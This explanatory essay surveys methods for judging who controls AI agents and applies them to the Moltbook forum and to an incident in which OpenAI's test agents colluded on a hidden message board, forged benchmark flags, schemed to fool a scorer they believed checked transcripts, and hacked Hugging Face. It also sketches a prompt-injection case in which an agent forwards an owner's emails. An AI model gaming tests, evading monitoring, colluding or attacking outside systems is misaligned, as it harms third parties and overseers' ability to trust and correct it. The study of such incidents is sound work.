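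Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on final scores. Eight applications got the higher score for actions because they could run arbitrary code, and seven got it for not involving the user. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but it was only 0.30 for actions. Developers often add their own tools, which a search for AutoGen's standard settings can miss.

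The settings can also mislead. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if it also has an automatic reply, so code that seems to require a person may run without one. One agent may also talk to the user while running several subordinate agents that never do. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several searches, and they have no general answer.

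The impact scores reflect what an agent could do, and only the oversight scores help show who decides. Both leave out the agent's goals, which depend on the model and on how people use the application.

### The role left to the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and imagine how an agent at each level would handle a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

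At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who comments on the agent's plan and can pause its work but may have no direct way to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

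*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a risk-management scheme for rating the agents that companies build for themselves, has since adopted the scale to measure autonomy. But the scale's labels are easy to confuse with those of an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside it. If a salesman describes a "consultant-level agent" without naming the scale, the buyer can't tell how autonomous it is. The older scale uses "consultant" for an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, while the newer one uses it for the user of an agent that leads the work.

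A low level doesn't mean that a person was in charge, because a "user" in this framework can be another AI agent. If a chatbot sends orders to a medical agent that acts only on those orders, the medical agent is at level 1, even when no human is watching either agent.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang object that reading code can't capture how an agent and its user interact, a limitation that Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge. They propose an assisted evaluation instead. Evaluators first run the agent on test tasks without help, and it gets level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. Otherwise they repeat the test with a person giving approvals, then advice, and so on, until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

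This procedure doesn't fit the definition well. A better model needs less help, so it would get a higher level with no change to the design, yet the paper's main argument is that autonomy can be set separately from capability. The level also depends on which tasks are chosen. The shop's overnight email agent, which must ask its owner before refunding more than £50, could reach level 5 on a batch of small complaints but drop to level 4 if the batch included several £80 claims.

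### Records of use

Users don't always play the role that a designer gave them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines records of what they do. Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, but could examine only single tool calls, such as one file edit or one sent email, from agents that other companies had built on its models.

Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell slightly. These figures predate the models of late 2026, so current turns may well be longer.

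As Claude Code users gained experience, they approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users no longer checking every action in advance and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves each action has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which need more correction. Part of the increase in automatic approval may come from users eventually changing a setting, since Claude Code asks for manual approval by default.

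On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. An observer who counted only interruptions would miss many of the points where a person regained control.

How long an agent runs is a poor measure of who was in control. A faster model or several agents working in parallel will finish the same job sooner without giving the user any more say. This is why Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy.

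The data on other companies' agents are broader but weaker. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. That is probably an upper limit, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. However, the figure would miss any later review by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see. Claude also rated each call's autonomy from 1 to 10. Routine system checks during heartbeats averaged 8.0, among the highest scores, although a heartbeat may only work through a checklist that somebody wrote. Anthropic gave Claude no rigid criteria for each score and treats the results as comparative. Because the scores are a model's own judgments about autonomy, they are an unreliable standard for checking people's judgments.

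### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment that, unlike these methods, directly tests whether the software was choosing. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (the rule that links what it observes to what it does) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as any valve, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

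In the simplest example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left.

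Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that *q* is 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts to head left. Moving the cheese back to the right and making the ice so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25 should have the same effect. A clockwork mouse built to head right would head right in every case.

A further experiment can show the purpose of the mouse's choice. Suppose where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If changes to the ice now don't affect its behaviour, the mouse cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into a procedure that varies one part of a system at a time and identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the procedure is correct under five assumptions, including that every agent chooses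 optimally.

An experimenter can tell a fixed script from a planner by changing the circumstances and watching whether the software adapts. Suppose a shop's payment service starts rejecting refunds below £40 but still issues vouchers, and someone adds this news to the notes that the shop's software reads each night. A script with the line "refund £30 for a late parcel" still attempts the refund, while a planner offers a voucher. The experimenter should pick a change that no programmer is likely to have foreseen, because a script can also contain a line for sending a voucher when a refund fails. The software must also have a way to learn of the change, because a planner that doesn't know about it will attempt the refund too.

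A script can't adapt by itself when circumstances change, but if its owner would rewrite it on hearing the news, the script and the owner together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues make this point about a thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it as before, but designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat. By their definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. This is the most useful part of the paper for disputes about control, because it helps people identify where the adapting happens.

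Kenton and colleagues say that most programs trained by trial and error aren't agents once training ends, because their policy no longer changes. Language models are harder to classify because, although they are also fixed during a run, they can read about a new situation and respond to it. One could call that a new policy or the old policy with new information. The answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision also depends on that choice.

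The procedure also fails when a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, because it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. An assistant that faithfully pursues its owner's goal comes close to this case, so the procedure may be least able to separate the two when the assistant is working well. The procedure also requires a system that investigators can rerun under altered conditions, but after an incident they may have only a record of what happened once.

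### Four verdicts on the shop's agent

Suppose the shop's overnight agent runs in a container, has a step limit and keeps logs. In one month of logs, its runs last about six minutes, it asks the owner to approve four large refunds, and she never interrupts it. The last column of the table shows what would change if she had written all the replies in advance and the software only matched them to messages.

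| Method | Verdict on the overnight agent | If the owner had written every reply |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | Middle score on all five attributes | Lower score for orchestration, otherwise the same |
| User's role | Level 4, with the owner as approver | Still level 4 |
| Usage records | Short runs, four approvals, no interruptions | Much the same |
| Causal test | The software changes its methods when it learns of new consequences | The software doesn't change, though the owner would |

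The code and the role suggest moderate supervision, while the records suggest hardly any. All three are accurate, because the owner kept the power to approve large refunds but seldom had to use it. She was asleep, so the fact that she didn't interrupt the agent is weak evidence that she was satisfied.

Only the causal test clearly distinguishes a model that composes replies from software that looks them up. But it would give the same result whether or not the person overseeing the system stayed up all night ready to switch it off, so it can't replace the other methods. Only the records might show that she approved refunds without thinking, for instance if each approval came a second after the request.

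None of the methods reliably identifies who set the goal. If a stranger had planted instructions in an email telling the agent to forward its owner's messages, the agent's code and level would be unchanged. The agent might even pass the causal test by finding another way to forward the messages if its first attempt failed. An investigator would have to read the transcript to find the stranger's instructions.

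### Time horizons measure difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes well-known "time horizons" measured in hours. A 50% time horizon of five hours means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that time horizons don't show how long an agent can work by itself, so they aren't a direct measure of autonomy.

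To calculate the 50% horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve in which the log-odds of success are *a* − *b* log *t*, where *t* is the human working time. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the log-odds are zero. The agent's own running time isn't part of the formula. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

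In a January 2026 clarification, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes. Anthropic's study, published in February, found that the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length was about 42 minutes. The first figure measures how hard a task is and the second measures how long an agent ran before it stopped, so they don't conflict.

The control structure in METR's tests is also much the same for every model. Researchers start the run, set the goal and impose limits, and the model chooses the steps. A rising time horizon therefore shows that models can do harder work under those conditions, but not whether people supervise them less. An agent with a very short horizon could check an inbox every half hour for a year without anyone supervising it. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same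 logic, answering customer emails all night is a short task done many times.

Even as a measure of difficulty, the horizon has become imprecise for strong models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite METR introduced in January (METR, 2026) had 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, but only five had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

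Tenfold increases in time horizon aren't all equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### What outsiders can check

All four methods for judging control require access that outsiders often lack. Code inspection requires the scaffold's code, which is public for OpenClaw but not for most commercial products. An assisted evaluation requires a working copy of the agent, and the causal test requires a copy whose environment the experimenter can change. The usage records belong to the companies that run the products.

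Developers' disclosures don't provide the missing information. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey led by Leon Staufer, examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found that transparency varied between companies and that most shared little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. An outsider may therefore have to accept a company's word about when its agent asks for approval, or rely on indirect evidence such as when an account posts.

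Sometimes no single company has the whole record. Anthropic says it can't reliably group the requests that a customer's agent sends to its models into sessions. It can see that a model called for an email to be sent, but not that a timer started the run or whether an employee checked the email, because those steps are on the customer's side.

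## Moltbook: public judgments checked against posting times

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum that admits only AI agents as members, though anyone can read it. It opened in late January 2026, and within days people were arguing about whether its members were acting on their own. Almost nobody in the argument could see the agents' instructions or transcripts, but every post had a public timestamp, and one researcher used the timestamps to try to settle the question.

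*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. Its owner installs an instruction file from Moltbook, which adds the site to the agent's heartbeat timer. Each time the timer wakes the agent, it downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The people who run Moltbook therefore write some of the instructions that the agents on it follow, a fact that most of the public argument left out.

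### What observers saw

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Agents announced a religion called Crustafarianism, with crustaceans and moulting as its symbols. Some published manifestos that declared humanity obsolete, and others seemed to be inventing a private language. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Elon Musk wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity", and a cryptocurrency token rose 1,800% on the idea that the machines were sentient.

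*Best Of Moltbook*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, was enthusiastic too, but its author ran a small test. He asked his own Claude agent to take part, and its comments resembled the others on the site, so a model could clearly produce this kind of material. Comments on Moltbook were also arriving too quickly for people to have typed them all. But he expected owners' prompts to range from "post about whatever you want" to finished text for the agent to copy, and he warned that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human.

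That warning matters because the public mostly saw the interesting posts. People could have written only one post in a hundred and still account for most of the screenshots in circulation, if theirs were the funniest or most alarming. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

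### Seventeen thousand owners

On 31 January the security company Wiz told Moltbook that its database was open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site claimed 1.5 million agents but had about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Anyone could use a script to register agents repeatedly. A person could also publish as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request, because the site could not check whether a model had written a post.

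The database also contained the secret keys of existing agents. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that outsiders could use the flaw to take control of any agent and post whatever they liked. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the flaw independently of Wiz. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that 404 Media verified the exposed keys itself. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots", a statement that Fortune (2026) repeated.

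These findings show that a post on Moltbook need not have come from a model. They don't show how often people exploited the flaw, and the 88-to-1 ratio is easy to misread. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found about 1.6 million registered agents on 2 February, of which only 20,894 had ever posted. Most of the "fleets" were empty registrations. By March, Zerhoudi and colleagues had found 106,916 X accounts with an agent on Moltbook, and all but eight had exactly one.

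Zerhoudi and colleagues go too far in concluding that there were no bot farms, because one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of the owners' accounts had a default picture and no biography. Li found that four agents produced 32% of all comments in the first ten days. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, and Li attributes all four agents to one person's script.

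The number of agents per owner is poor evidence of who wrote the posts. Someone with fifty agents is less likely to be typing each agent's posts than someone with one.

### Li's measure of regularity

Li reasoned that an agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, and that an owner who steps in to prompt it will make those intervals less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean.

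Suppose one agent posts after gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, so the coefficient of variation is 0.18. Another agent posts after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Its mean gap is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.2 hours, so the coefficient is 1.3. Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation, one above 1 as a sign of human prompting, and anything in between as ambiguous.

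The second version of the paper covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents, from the launch to 10 February. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts that Li required to classify an agent. Of these, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and 29.9% fell in between.

Li then used keywords to find which agent first posted about each of six themes that had attracted attention. The first agents to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all posted irregularly. The first anti-human post came from an agent with a coefficient of 0.88, in the ambiguous range. The agents that first mentioned a secret language or used the phrase "my human" had posted too little to classify. Li emphasises that no theme started with a clearly autonomous agent, and concludes that the religion, the manifestos and the claims of consciousness were probably human performances.

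Four classifiable agents are too few to support that. Only 15.3% of agents overall were regular, so four picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.51). At least three of the four would be irregular about 39% of the time.

The keyword search also has problems. Li's keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers the post something a careful human would compose, but language models often write such essays too. The first agent to use a word also doesn't necessarily inspire the others to use it. Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents "start a discussion about AI/agent life", which could have independently prompted thousands of posts about consciousness. Li accepts this kind of explanation for the phrase "my human",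 because a similar phrase appears in the file.

The coefficient also describes an agent's whole history and can't show what triggered a particular post. *Best Of Moltbook* notes that an owner known as rk said their agent had started the Crustafarianism community "while I slept". Li's data can't refute this, because if rk often prompted the agent during the day, its record would be irregular even if a timer triggered the founding post at night.

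### What a timer looks like from outside

A short calculation, which isn't in Li's paper, shows how demanding the threshold for autonomy is. Suppose an agent wakes every *T* hours and posts with probability *p* each time, regardless of what it did before. The gap between posts is *T* multiplied by the number of wake-ups it takes to get one. That number has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

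coefficient of variation = √(1 − *p*).

The length of the timer doesn't affect the coefficient. The coefficient is below 0.5 only when *p* is greater than 0.75, so an agent counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts half the time has a coefficient of 0.71, and one that posts a tenth of the time has 0.95. Both are ambiguous by Li's standard, even if no person ever intervenes. Since Moltbook's checklist made posting optional, an agent that was selective about when to post would look less autonomous than one that posted every time.

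Errors also occur in the other direction. An agent with five posts has only four gaps between them, which can be similar by chance. If the five posts come at random times, the coefficient is below 0.5 either 13% or 20% of the time, depending on which of the two usual formulas for the standard deviation is used. Some of the agents Li classified as regular may therefore have had no posting rhythm.

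The simple agent in this calculation never gets a coefficient above 1 in the long run, so something else must explain most of the irregular group. Human prompting could, but so could a change of timer. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's files and found that the recommended interval fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks. An agent that posted at every wake-up for five days under each setting would have about 30 gaps of four hours and 240 of half an hour. Its coefficient would be 1.24, so Li would count it as human-prompted even though it had followed its timer.

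Scripts can post even more irregularly. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 busiest agents that were still active in early March, and 99 had irregular timing. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest agent produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too short for a human typist. The analysis shows that automated accounts often work in bursts separated by long pauses. It isn't an exact test of Li's method, because it includes comments, which Li excluded, and sets the threshold for irregularity at 0.7.

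Even a perfect measure of timing would show only who or what started a run. The table applies Li's thresholds to four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | What triggers the post | Who chooses the content | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner writes an anti-human slogan and schedules it every four hours | A timer | The owner | Autonomous |
| The agent wakes every four hours, and the model posts half the time on a topic of its choice | A timer | The model | Ambiguous |
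| The owner wakes the agent at odd moments and leaves the topic to the model | The owner | The model | Probably human |
| A script publishes stock text in bursts | The script | The script's author | Probably human |

The third arrangement does occur. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers ran their own OpenClaw agents, describes people triggering heartbeats by hand, for instance by sending an agent a message telling it to check its email.

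### The shutdown as a check

Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, so Li checked it against the posts' content. Li scored posts for signs of human influence, such as advertising, reports of a completed assignment and laboured talk about being an AI. In the first ten days of data, these signs were somewhat more common among agents that posted at irregular intervals. The association disappeared in the full two weeks, with a Cramér's V of 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

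Li explains the result by saying that timing and content capture different things, since an agent can advertise without prompting and an owner can tell an agent to write about philosophy. That is true, but if both signals revealed human influence, they should agree at least a little. The result gives no reason to think that either signal reveals it.

The paper's main evidence comes from an outage. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, and when it came back, every agent needed a new login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular posting times, compared with 36.9% of all classifiable agents in the first ten days of data. Li takes this as confirmation that the irregular agents were the ones people were directing.

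But the reset affected every agent, and somebody had to log each one in again before its timer could resume. An early return is therefore evidence that the owner was attentive, which doesn't establish that the owner wrote the posts. An owner who checked the site every hour would have been back early even if they never suggested a topic, and one who was away for the weekend would have been back late even if they dictated every word.

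The outage also distorts the measure it is meant to confirm. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, with 20 such gaps and one gap of 44 hours while the site is down, its coefficient is 1.44, well into the irregular range. Li removed gaps shorter than one second but describes no correction for the outage. Any agent that posted both before and after the outage would have one of these long gaps, while an agent that joined later would not. The early returners could therefore look irregular just because of that gap.

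Even the dates of the shutdown are doubtful. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but gives a start of 17:35 UTC on 31 January and an end of 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which are almost 68 hours apart. By those times, the site was offline for all of 2 February. But Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a spike in activity around that day, and Li counted 101 comments from the four prolific commenters on that date. The outage may have been partial, or the dates may be wrong. Li did the study in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

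Li also argues that any theme that faded after the restart must have depended on human effort. Anti-human posts fell by a factor of three in the first analysis and seven in the second. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions, also fell by a factor of about 2.5. Themes could have faded because jokes and fashions fade on any forum, or because the membership was changing quickly.

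The timestamps support some conclusions about what triggered posts, but they don't show who chose the content. If an agent has dozens of evenly spaced posts, a timer or script almost certainly triggered them, because few people would keep that up by hand. If the spacing is uneven, no single steady schedule produced the whole record, but the cause could be a person, a script, a new setting or an outage. Li's claim that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" goes well beyond this evidence, and so did the earlier claims that the agents had invented a religion by themselves. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) is more cautious, acknowledging that some posts may come from humans imitating agents and presenting its findings as patterns on the site, not as clean evidence about autonomous agents.

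### Who chose the content

Owners can shape what an agent posts without prompting individual posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points to the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and compares the result to a "programmable persona". It also acknowledges that some owners leave far more open than others. For example, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a Moltbook agent whose file grants it "FULL autonomy" and includes instructions to pick its own topics and not wait for human input. The model could choose the subject of its next post because a person had instructed it to take the initiative.

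In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners and surveyed another 53 about what they did with their agents. All of them had agents whose posts were unusually distinct from other agents'. Fifty of the 53 had changed their agent's set-up at some point, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. One man had started his agent on food affordability and broadened its scope to finance when its replies became repetitive. Another avoided giving his agent a narrow task because he hoped it would have an original thought. He talked to it at length about books that had influenced him, which he called giving it "a library card". Posting times might not show either kind of help.

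An owner's influence may also be unintentional. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X and measured 43 features of topic, values, mood and style. On 37 of them, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher. The correlations were weak; the strongest, for use of capital letters and talk of cryptocurrency, were both 0.17. Most of the correlations persisted among agents with no public biography, and Luo and colleagues think that agents absorb their owners' habits from everyday use. Private configuration files could also contribute, as could owners who wrote the posts themselves. If everyday use is the main cause, an agent's post can reflect its owner's habits even when the owner neither asked for the post nor knew about it.

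Around 1 March, Moltbook added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" to its checklist, and posts per day fell by 48%. This before-and-after comparison has only four days of data after the change, so the drop may have had other causes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored general encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist.

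The same study found that more than 91% of authors never commented under their own posts. It suggests that this may be because the checklist had no step for checking replies until March, rather than because of indifference. But when a new version made replies the first priority, participation hardly changed over the next four days, so the explanation remains unproven.

Some studies did find behaviour that nobody is known to have requested. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. They posted more after one of their posts had attracted many upvotes, and they objected when others broke a community's norms. The models may have been responding to approval on their own, but owners who saw a post succeed could also have prompted their agents more often, and the activity counts would look the same in both cases. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found little open disagreement when they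 used a program to classify how comments relate to posts. It labelled only 0.01% of the relations as conflicts.

*Agents of Chaos* gives a reason to doubt that much happened without instructions. Its OpenClaw agents could use heartbeats and scheduled jobs to act on their own initiative, but very rarely did. They usually asked for detailed directions instead, even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling may explain some of this, but the pattern continued after the researchers fixed the fault.

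The clearest sign of the models' own contribution is how similar the agents were. The agents kept the same flattering tone, much the same vocabulary and nearly interchangeable self-descriptions through all six changes to Moltbook's instructions that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined. Lai and colleagues found that a typical agent's posts covered a much narrower range than a Reddit user's, and that the range shrank further over the agent's first weeks. The owners of the more varied agents tended to value originality more and to supply broader material. This suggests that a strange and original post, the kind that persuaded people that the agents were acting on their own, is more likely than a bland one to come from an agent with an involved owner. The study is observational, however, and doesn't show that those owners wrote the posts.

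## How engineers infer intent from an agent's records

The public could see when Moltbook's agents posted but not why. Intent can be hard to judge even with an agent's transcripts, though they should make it much easier for an engineer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Outside investigators got more than a thousand of those agents' transcripts but still had to revise their account substantially twice.

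### People set the test and agents chose the means

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task names a program and a vulnerability in it, and the agent must use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment without direct internet access. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

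Some of the tasks were impossible by accident. A real vulnerability may offer no route to the flag, and Wijk and colleagues explain that this can be hard to determine. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible for this reason. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

People at OpenAI started the runs and set the goal. Their instructions limited each agent to the named vulnerability, and an agent that did anything else would supposedly fail. The agents chose the rest, including whether to contact one another and which outside systems to attack. Nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target, although California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

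It is harder to say who could have stopped the agents. OpenAI was able to end the runs but didn't understand what was happening in them. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared software store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that on 20 July it found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had locked out the last of them a week before that discovery.

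### From stolen answers to an imagined check

OpenAI (2026) gave the first explanation of the attack on 21 July, when it announced that its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. The next day, Fatimah (2026) used the phrase "went rogue" in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, but the behaviour OpenAI described was closer to that of a student stealing an answer key. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face made its own account more cautious on 30 July, replacing strong wording about an answer key with a statement about apparent connections.

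Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a different explanation in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a message board that other agents had improvised. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most weren't primarily looking for answers, because the board already had a way to produce them. Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested how to generate the flag for any task. A few hours later, another agent that had obtained its real flag confirmed that the generated one matched it.

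The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer, the software that marks each attempt, to examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. So instead of simply submitting these flags, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of their search for information about it. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed with the generated flags on the first night.

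This mistake is useful evidence. If we take Dennett's intentional stance and assume the agents wanted to pass and understood the scorer, we would expect them to submit their flags on 9 July and stop. If we assume they held the false belief, we would expect the days of extra work. The answer-key explanation doesn't easily explain those days, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so about two days after the board had found a general way to get answers.

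### How the investigators reached the motive

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. During the first two visits, they had the contents of the message board and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To find out how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. The result suggested that their transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

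OpenAI then provided a larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated the check with another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained.

The larger set also changed what they thought the messages meant. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Cotra says that before the third visit they knew the agents had names and issued holds and vetoes to one another, but not whether this organised anything or was "some sort of weird play-acting". Once they had both the senders' and the readers' transcripts, they could see whether a message changed what its reader did. For example, one agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a private dataset. It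 dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get into a system.

Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers.

The investigators studied the motives of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. They had other AI agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and label every reason each attacker expressed for joining.

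| Reason the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The software also chose a primary motive for each agent. This was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

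These numbers correct the first explanation less than they might seem to. Nearly nine in ten agents wanted solutions or records, and the two primary motives would be tied if the software had wrongly put 15 of the 100 in the scorer group instead of the solutions group. Wijk and colleagues say they didn't have time to inspect the labels carefully. They also say the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts for some purpose other than finding a solution. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

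The order of events is stronger evidence than the labels. The board had its general method for producing flags early on 9 July, and from that evening until the attack began, most activity on the board was about fooling the scorer. But this explains the board's shared project better than it explains why each of the 700 attackers took part. Many had only just found the board and had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. Some may have joined mainly because the others were doing it.

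### What the records can't settle

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that they took some time to notice. It often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may make the agents seem more honest or better organised than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

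Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the main board, and agents also communicated in other places. Readers of the published report see less of the evidence, because OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had to paraphrase many of the others. The investigation didn't cover events after 13 July, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

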